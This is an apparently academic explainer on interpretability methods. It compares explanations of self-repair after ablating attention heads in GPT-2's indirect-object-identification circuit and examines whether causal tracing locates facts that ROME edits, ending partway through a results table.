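At least four things could produce a self-repair of 0.3. A backup component that is normally inactive could become active. A component that had been counteracting the ablated head could do so less once the head was gone. Normalization could amplify the remaining signal. Or the ablation could have put the network into a state that no real input produces, so we might learn little from the response about normal operation.

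The first two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a component P adds 2 to the score of the right answer. In one network, an opponent subtracts 70% of whatever P adds. (Rushing and Nanda use the same proportion to illustrate what they call erasure.) In the other network, a backup adds nothing when P is present and 1.4 when P is missing. The table gives the final score.

| Network | Intact | P ablated | Partner ablated | Both ablated |
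|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and an opponent | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P and a dormant backup | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating P lowers the score by 0.6 in both networks, although P's direct effect was 2. Self-repair is therefore 1.4 in both, and so is the interaction between P and its partner (+1.4). Freezing the partner doesn't distinguish the networks either. If we ablate P and hold the partner at its intact output, so that it cannot respond, the score falls by a further 1.4 in each network.

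If the behavior survives whenever the score is above zero, P alone is a breaking set in the first network, which has no spare copy of any component. The smallest breaking set in the second network has two members. Ablating P's partner both before and after removing P distinguishes the two networks. In the first, ablating the opponent raises the score while P is present and has no effect once P is removed. In the second, ablating the backup has no effect while P is present but lowers the score once P is removed.

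The third explanation involves LayerNorm, an operation that divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head with nothing but this normalization after it:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

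where $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after ablation. Say the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the factor has produced nearly all of the self-repair in the earlier example, with no other component responding.

One study estimates that, across many layers, normalization makes up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but it treats this figure as a rough indication. The raw ratios were often extreme, so the study limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100%.

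Normalization should matter less for the IOI task. It scales all the logits by the same factor, so a 2% increase in that factor adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.05 to a logit difference of 2.5. For the same reason, rescaling the final stream barely affects which token ranks first. If the behavior is defined as producing the right token, this kind of self-repair can't explain why it survived the removal.

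The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Ablating the compensating part in the intact model | Ablating it after the primary part is gone | Gradually removing the primary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | Little effect | Behavior gets worse | No response until some threshold, if the backup works like a switch |
| Standing opponent | Behavior improves | Less improvement, or none | Response begins at once, in proportion |
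| Normalization | No particular part to ablate | Freezing the normalization factor removes the repair | Response follows the length of the stream |
| Abnormal activations | No clear prediction | Result depends on the replacement value | Little response while the activations stay in their normal range |

### Removing the primary heads first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups by measuring each head's importance twice, before and after removing a chosen primary set $S$. Let $z$ be the logits of the intact model, with subscripts for whatever has been ablated. The score of a candidate $u$ is

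$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much an ablation changes the output. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A high value for $u$ means that ablating $u$ matters more once $S$ is gone. The change in $u$'s effect is the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, so these don't have to be measured one by one. In the toy networks, with squared changes in the output score standing in for $\mathcal{E}$, the dormant backup gets +1.96 and the opponent gets −1.96. The method can therefore distinguish these two cases, which self-repair, interaction and freezing do not distinguish.

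In the earlier preemption example, patching one component at a time missed the backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup's activation and gradient in the intact model may not reveal it either. In their construction, the output in some direction $w$ has the coefficient

$$q + (1 - q)\,a_b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation. While $q = 1$, the coefficient is 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero, exactly as for an irrelevant unit $n$ with the same activation. Any score that uses only a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must then rate $b$ and $n$ equally. Once the primary set is gone, the coefficient is just $a_b$, and $b$ is all that keeps the output going.

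They tested the method on GPT-2 small, taking the three Name Movers as the primary set. Setting all three to zero lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads and checked how highly the eight documented backups placed, using AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head (0.5 is chance). Their score reached an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by their ablation effect in the intact model and 0.758 for ranking them by their effect after the removal without subtracting the earlier effect. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups.

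The most convincing control used other sets of three heads whose removal does similar damage. Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random triples and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in lost performance, total change to the output and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an AUC of about 0.40. If the backups were only responding to the network being in an abnormal state, an equally large disturbance elsewhere should have revealed them too. Normalization doesn't explain the ranking either. When Gong and colleagues held all the normalization factors at their intact values, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance and the AUC rose to 0.983.

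Intact-model measurements may work better in practice than the proof suggests, because backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant and the proof covers only three kinds of measurement. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the Name Movers gave 0.93. Both rankings require knowing the primary heads or their function, but so does conditional co-ablation, because someone must supply the primary set $S$. Adding four unrelated heads to $S$ lowered the AUC of conditional co-ablation to 0.74.

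Evidence from outside the IOI task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with how much repair each head contributed, using four kinds of primary set and three types of prompt for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

To check that the backups cause the repair, they ablated the Name Movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Self-repair is the Name Movers' direct effect of 2.52 minus the fall of 0.28, or 2.24, so the frozen backups account for roughly a quarter of it. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score on the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. A large drop from freezing therefore shows that the frozen heads produce some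 of the response but, as in the toy networks, doesn't show whether they were waking up or relaxing.

Their direct contributions to the logit difference suggest that both happened:

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

*Copy Suppression* (2023) proposes measuring a component's share of self-repair as the change in its contribution divided by the total change across components later in the network than the ablated ones. By this measure, the documented backup heads supply about 49% of the compensation among heads, and the other heads supply 51%. Before the ablation, those other heads as a group had been pushing against the correct name. Gong and colleagues describe the result as a handoff to a backup branch, but that description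 fits only about half of the compensation.

The eight backup heads also contributed in the intact model, where ablating them together lowered the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than ablating the three Name Movers did. Ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. This is good evidence of redundancy between the two groups. But the logit difference was still 1.27, and the model chose the right name 71% of the time, so by most criteria the eleven heads are not a breaking set.

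Gong and colleagues came much closer with a different set of eleven heads, the Name Movers plus the eight from the gradient-based score. Removing them cut accuracy to 18%. Removing them also changed the model's output on unrelated text about five times as much, so part of the damage probably has little to do with IOI.

### Compensation as a standing response

A full ablation measures behavior only with and without the component. Many response curves fit those two points, including a straight line and a sudden switch. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore vary the strength of the intervention.

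They start with two matched prompts, one true statement and one false, and ask the model for a verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on the first prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the second. With midpoint $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the component to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which prompt was given, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite prompt. Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, so zero, mean and resample ablation can all be described by their values of $\lambda$.

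In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry between 53% and 57% of the verdict. They call these the core. They changed the core's dose and measured how much a later unit $r$ (a neuron or a direction in the weights) contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by giving $r$ its value from the opposite prompt, with the core dosed in that run too, and recording how much of the verdict disappeared. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the contribution was close to a straight line,

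$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. If the slope is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and they call the unit a counterweight. They call units with a positive slope relays.

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights is high partly because they chose only units that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

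One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B illustrates what the law implies. For true statements, its intercept is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16, so its predicted contribution in the intact model is −2.94, which strongly opposes the correct verdict. Removing the core's signal changes the contribution to −1.78. The neuron still opposes the correct verdict, but less strongly, so it appears to compensate even though it doesn't replace the core's function. The example neurons from the other three models also have negative intercepts, so they oppose the correct verdict at $\lambda = 0$. They support it only at doses where the core favors the wrong verdict, as expected of neurons that oppose whatever the core is doing.

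Ahmad and colleagues tested the law by fitting each line to the responses at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measuring the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, almost any smooth curve would predict the responses well, and a quadratic did better than the line. The test is therefore mainly evidence against an abrupt switch. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the response levels off and the law fails.

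The law also distinguishes opponents from backups less sharply than the word "counterweight" suggests. A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more when the core contributes less, which is true of every backup. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ fits the law perfectly, but it contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 once the signal is gone. To tell whether a unit was opposing the behavior, we need its value at $\lambda = 1$ as well as its slope.

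Other evidence supports the idea that the response is built into the network. The base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, showed the same compensation in the same neurons. The alignment between the core's output weights and a later unit's input weights predicted which units would have steep slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment could not predict the sign of the slope, and a dormant backup would presumably need aligned weights too.

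Gong and colleagues' own data fit this picture better than their vocabulary of dormancy and waking does. They scaled down the output of the three Name Movers in steps and measured the average loss from ablating one documented backup:

| Name Mover output removed | Logit difference | Loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
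| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, which is almost perfectly linear, and the response begins with the first step. The backups are redundant in the sense that they matter more when the Name Movers are gone. But the average shows no sign of a threshold, so "dormant" is misleading. (An average over eight heads could hide individual heads that switch on at different points.)

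### The dispute over the IOI backups

Ahmad and colleagues also ran their experiment on GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts with the two names swapped. Their core was the two Name Movers in layer 9. Ten heads from the published work on the circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to changes in the core. Seven followed the linear law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behavior is the release of a coupling that was already active.

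Vaidyanathan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about several of the same heads. Wang and colleagues had labeled L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 as backups. As mentioned earlier, these three heads look like duplicates of the Name Movers but have about the same effect with or without them. The table lists the changes in each head's noising effect beside the slopes from the dose experiment.

| Head | Effect of noising it, before and after ablating the Name Movers | Slope in the dose experiment (standard error) |
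|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (Negative Name Mover) | −1.25 → +0.27 | −0.886 (0.021) |
| L11H2 | −0.36 → +0.24 | −0.127 (0.010) |
| L10H2 | +0.05 → +0.31 | −0.084 (0.006) |
| L10H6 | rises by 0.10 | −0.012 (0.007), not significant |
| L11H9 | rises by 0.07 | −0.018 (0.002) |
| L10H10 | changes by at most 0.02 | −0.018 (0.007) |
| L10H1 | changes by at most 0.02 | −0.004 (0.006), not significant |
| L9H0 | changes by at most 0.02 | same layer as the core, so it cannot respond |

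The results of the two experiments agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. L10H7, L11H2 and L10H2 respond most in both experiments, and L10H1 responds in neither. L10H10's slope is statistically significant but about a fiftieth of L10H7's.

The heads play different roles in the intact model. L10H7 clearly works against the task. It is a copy-suppression head, so it attends to a name the model is about to predict and lowers that name's score. When the Name Movers predict the name less strongly, L10H7 attends to it less and suppresses it less. L11H2 also harms the task in the intact model, but it helps about as much as L10H2 once the Name Movers are removed. L10H2 comes closest to a traditional backup, although its response to the dose is roughly linear.

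L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 seem to have been called backups because Wang and colleagues defined the category as heads whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after they knocked out the Name Movers. A head that contributed steadily before and after the knockout would meet that test too. If these three are steady contributors, they are better evidence that several heads share the computation in the intact model than the true backups are, because their effect doesn't depend on the knockout.

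According to *Copy Suppression*, the Backup Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers respond to the removal of the Name Movers through different mechanisms. When the Name Movers predict a name, the backups attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. A backup raises the score of a name it attends to, while a negative head lowers it. Both responses to the removal therefore favor the correct name, because the backups raise its score more and the negative heads lower it less. On this account, the Name Movers' output was already reducing the backups' attention to the name in the intact model. "The backup switches on" and "a standing coupling relaxes" could then describe the same event, the first by what the head writes and the second by what it reads.

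*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two mechanisms in another model, Pythia-410M. The first test removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backups contributed more, and copy suppression almost disappeared. A second test subtracted the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place everywhere else. The copy-suppression heads still shifted toward the correct answer, while the backups, on average, barely responded or responded slightly negatively. So it seems that the copy-suppression heads react to the missing output itself, whereas the backups respond only after something else in the network changes.

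Rushing and Nanda speculate more generally that many heads can do the same task, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the task is complete. On this view, a backup head is an ordinary Name Mover that usually runs after another head has already done the task. In their tests, backup heads copied names in other kinds of text without any ablation. They also began copying names in IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have such replacements, so the account can't apply to every kind of head.

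### How much depends on the ablation method

The choice of ablation method strongly affects the amount of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the highest direct effect. The normalization factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation. For another head, which had only normalization after it, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have wrongly concluded that a backup component was compensating for the head.

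Variation in the dose, $\lambda$, is another reason for the noise. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives the component either nearly its normal value ($\lambda$ near 1) or nearly the opposite one ($\lambda$ near −1), depending on the statement sampled. Mean ablation is neutral on average but not for each prompt. Under mean ablation, $\lambda$ fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one of the two IOI Name Movers and on 8% for the other.

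The ablation method matters much less for identifying which heads compensate. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with zeros, averages, resampled values and random values of matching mean and variance, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Differences in ablation method therefore probably don't explain why some documented backups fail to respond. The 2% rule is a simpler explanation, although Wang and colleagues used averages and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a corrupted prompt.

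L10H6 may be an exception. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues deleted the Name Movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues also saw its effect grow. In the dose experiment, however, its slope was indistinguishable from zero. The choice of core can't explain this, because the only Name Mover missing from the core, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H6 and so cannot influence it. A more likely reason is that the dose experiment changes *which* name the core promotes, while deletion also removes the signal that the model has copied a name. A head that responds to that signal would react to deletion but not to the swap. Nobody has tested this, but scaling the core's output and swapping its content in the same experiment would be an easy way to do so.

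The two estimates of normalization are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is a share of a deleted head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in three example neurons. They replaced the core's activation with one from the opposite prompt, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and they say their result doesn't apply to deletion.

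### Experiments that separate the explanations

A combination of four tests would distinguish a backup from an opponent, as long as they all use the same primary set, prompts and measure of behavior. No single test is enough, because a backup and an opponent can produce the same self-repair, the same interaction and the same loss when frozen.

1. Vary the dose of the primary component, with several doses close to the intact value. If the response begins immediately, the coupling was already present, whereas a flat stretch followed by a rise indicates a switch. It is worth varying both the content and the strength of the component's output, since L10H6 may respond to only one of them.
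2. Repeat the ablation with every normalization factor fixed at its intact value. The compensation that disappears is due to normalization.
3. Freeze each candidate at its intact output after removing the primary component, to find out how much of the remaining compensation passes through it.
4. Ablate each candidate with the primary component present and again with it absent, keeping the sign of both effects. Harm that appears only in the second case points to a backup. An improvement in the first case that vanishes in the second points to an opponent, and equal harm in both points to a component that was contributing in parallel all along.

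Apparent compensation could still be due to abnormal activations if it appears only under very strong interventions, only with one kind of replacement value, or equally after matched damage to other components. Keeping a component's activation between two values it takes naturally reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt.

In the IOI circuit, these tests would probably sort the compensating heads into several groups that affect $b$, the size of the smallest breaking set, differently. Backups and parallel contributors make $b$ larger because an experimenter has to remove them as well. An opponent whose suppression of the behavior only weakens after the ablation doesn't increase $b$. It makes the primary component look less important than its direct effect suggests, but once that component is gone, nothing is left to produce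 the behavior. A network can therefore show self-repair even when removing a single component is enough to break the behavior. The joint ablations of the Name Movers and backups are much better evidence of redundancy, because removing both groups did about twice the damage that their separate effects predicted.

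## Patching across layers, and editing at the layers it picks out

Researchers who study how language models recall facts usually work with whole layers instead of attention heads. They patch one layer after another, plot the effect against depth, and take a narrow peak as a sign that the computation is localized and a broad hump as a sign that it is distributed. But the curve's shape also depends on what they patch, how many layers they patch at once, and how they corrupt the prompt.

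### Causal tracing

The best-known method of this kind is causal tracing, a form of denoising that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings (initial vectors) of the subject's tokens and run the model again. It can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
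3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one token position and one layer. Let the remaining layers respond, and measure how far the probability recovers.

Repeating the third step for every position and layer gives a grid of effects. Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

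The early region was the new finding. The grid had a second strong region in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there.

### A layer's state and a layer's output

The state after layer 15 is the whole residual stream at that position, so it contains everything the first 15 layers have written there. If restoring it brings back "Seattle", the state contains enough information to produce "Seattle", but this doesn't show that layer 15 computed any of it. Even restoring a state from before the model has looked up the city can bring back the answer, because later layers can do the lookup once they have a clean subject.

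The curve for restored states should therefore rise where the subject's last token holds enough information about the subject, and fall where attention has copied the answer to later positions. The lookup could happen anywhere between these two points, or in several places.

Measuring what a layer adds requires restoring only its output, the vector that its MLP block or attention heads write to the residual stream. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This comes closer to testing a layer's contribution, but a clean output still reflects everything upstream of it, like the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example.

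Meng and colleagues' best evidence that the MLP blocks contribute comes from a further test. They restored the state at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values, so the MLP blocks couldn't respond to the clean state. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change. So the MLP blocks in the middle layers seem to turn a clean subject into something that later layers depend on. But the test implicates a range of layers, and can't show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

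### How the width of the window changes the curve

When they restored MLP outputs, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent layers at once and assigned the result to the middle of the window. A wide window can make a narrow effect look broad, as one might expect, but it can also do the opposite. Consider three invented networks in which restoring layers 11 to 20 brings back the answer completely:

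| What the behavior needs | Restoring one layer at a time | Restoring ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 only | Spike of 100% at layer 15 | Flat top of 100%, ten layers wide |
| Layers 11–20, each adding 10% | Low plateau of 10% | Triangle that peaks at 100% |
| Layers 11–20, all together | Nothing | Spike of 100% at a single point |

The wide window produces the sharpest peak in the network that needs ten layers at once and the broadest peak in the network that needs only one.

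Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the summed effects, respectively. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest that the restored layers may do something together that none of them can do alone, or that a restored window may keep corrupted information from passing through it.

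Part of the gap could come from measuring probability. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the right answer's logit, which starts at −4 relative to a single competitor. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, so five such effects add up to about 15 points. Restoring all five together raises it to 73%, an increase nearly five times as large, even though the layers' contributions to the logit are additive. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across the measures they tried, which included the logit difference.

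Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe a different distortion at the ends of the network in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. With a window of ten layers, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore tends to score higher than layers 1 to 4, whatever those layers do. With a narrower window, many of the peaks moved toward the first and last layers.

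The type of corruption matters at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject instead of adding noise, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in", the peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did. On some arithmetic tasks, though, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Noise can also damage more than the information it is meant to remove. In the IOI circuit, the Name Movers normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, the Name Movers split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the corruption was a swapped name.

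The measure also affects which token position appears most important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the logit difference ratio was 0.77, meaning the middle tokens had the larger effect.

### Editing the traced layer

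Meng and colleagues developed ROME to test where the weights store a fact. ROME edits one weight matrix in one MLP block. This matrix, $W$, turns the activations of the block's neurons into the vector the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which a key $k$ represents the subject and $Wk$ is what the block retrieves.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at the subject's last token. It then changes the matrix to

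$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys found in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other lookups. Multiplying by $k$ gives $\hat{W}k = v$, so the subject now retrieves the new vector.

These edits worked best at the last subject token. They carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the tracing peak, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store facts. But they also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

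Hase and colleagues tested the connection fact by fact instead of comparing two averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers with a five-layer window, then applied ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

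If editing works best where the model stores the fact, facts with strong tracing effects at a layer should be easiest to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

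The 94.7% probably comes mainly from ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer. This left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The score on paraphrases gives a better comparison, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so the tracing effect still explained very little of the remaining variance.

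Hase and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This suggests the result doesn't arise because most facts are so spread out that any edited layer contains part of them. The result also changed little when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

They also tried edits that were more like causal tracing: strengthening a fact, erasing it, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. The last has almost no practical use but closely matches the tracing set-up. It was the only variant with a clear positive relationship between tracing effect and edit success, and even there the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

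The way ROME chooses $v$ may explain much of this. It optimizes the model's final answer with every other layer in place, so $v$ can include whatever is needed to outweigh the old fact, wherever the model stores it. Erasing a fact by optimization has the same weakness, because an edit can lower the probability of "Seattle" without removing the association. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they summarize as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

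They conclude that causal tracing addresses where a model carries factual information during a run, whereas editing addresses where one can best intervene to change its output. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't refute the tracing result, but a successful edit can't confirm it either.

Later work has mostly supported this mismatch between tracing and editing, though it isn't universal. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), a follow-up study found the same weak correlations in more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing effects and edit success across layers in two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, three localization methods agreed closely, but edits also succeeded at layers well beyond the ones they picked out.

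Some researchers still choose their layers by tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chooses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because freezing the MLP outputs there had a much larger effect than freezing the attention outputs. It also compares edits at eight candidate layer ranges, which is the more direct way to find a good place to edit.

### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

ROME works at nearly every layer, so an edit is about equally likely to succeed wherever the model stores the fact. A successful edit therefore provides almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

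Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness and attention heads. They started from an earlier method that uses a simple classifier to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best separate true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ for the difference). Most people would accept that as evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

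But the fixed vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so they may have been poor interventions for the random heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set, using pairs of true and false answers. The edit to the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, but the edit to 16 random heads often did too.

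They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full fine-tuning on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the classifier. If that proportion held throughout the model, very roughly 200 heads could each be used to control truthfulness. The other 19 heads did worse, so these edits do show how much influence a head can have on the output, but they don't show that the head produces the behavior in the unedited model.

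An edit measures neither $s$ nor $b$. It doesn't test whether the edited unit is sufficient, because it doesn't ablate the other units, or whether the unit is necessary, because it adds information that wasn't there before. Edits are more useful as evidence when they fail almost everywhere. For example, ROME works considerably worse at token positions other than the last subject token. This supports a special role for that token, and the support is much stronger than what the layer-by-layer results provide for a particular layer.

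One can also check whether an edited fact behaves like an original one. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born and converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores. The first sign of South Africa among the top ten tokens came at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is only one example, but the edit looks much more like an override than a replacement of the stored fact.

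### Rephrasing the fact

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the wording of the prompt shouldn't matter much. Benz and colleagues traced several phrasings of the same facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
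| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

They treat these as exploratory observations and note that the traces tended to fall in the same region of the model, though not at a single layer. The differences may be smaller than they look. If a trace uses windows of ten layers, the windows centered on layers 12 and 16 share six layers. When a curve is nearly flat around its peak, small changes can also move the peak a long way.

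Another possibility is that the prompts require different computations. In both Space Needle prompts in the table, "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3, long before the traced layer. When Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" to the front of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared so early. They think the early layers were matching "downtown" with "Seattle", in which case part of the answer didn't come from the subject.

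*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger shift for rules, such as those that can be written as formulas. In GPT-J, tracing effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, but at layers 13 to 15 for instances of the rule. The paper treats these as separate storage sites for one piece of knowledge. The sites could equally hold different pieces of knowledge, since recognizing a formula and working out a case are different tasks.

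Training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) describes tracing results as suggesting "highly localized factual storage", yet in one of its models, Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Probably either tuning changed how the model uses the facts, or the curve already had several nearly equal high points. It seems unlikely that tuning moved all the facts six layers deeper.

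### Several paths through the layers

Causal tracing finds layers that help restore an answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, look instead for a sequence of layers that is enough to produce it. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They track the vectors at the positions of the name and use two operations.

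The lock operation copies the state after some layer into all later layers at those positions, so later layers cannot add to it. The name needs no further processing after the earliest layer that can be locked with the model still answering "German". On average, this was layer 4.61 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 in Qwen3 8B.

The isolate operation tests a candidate path, such as layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel", and layer 8 receives layer 4's output. For the name's own stream, this is equivalent to zero-ablating layers 5, 6 and 7. In the skipped layers, later tokens that attend to the name receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer would be "English". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for that answer.

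The search is greedy. It starts from the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats this from the layer where it landed. In the example, locking works from layer 9. Jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so the first step is layer 4, and the next is layer 8. To look for alternatives, Hochman and colleagues run the search again and let the path end anywhere in the model. They did this for 2,000 prompts per model:

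| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
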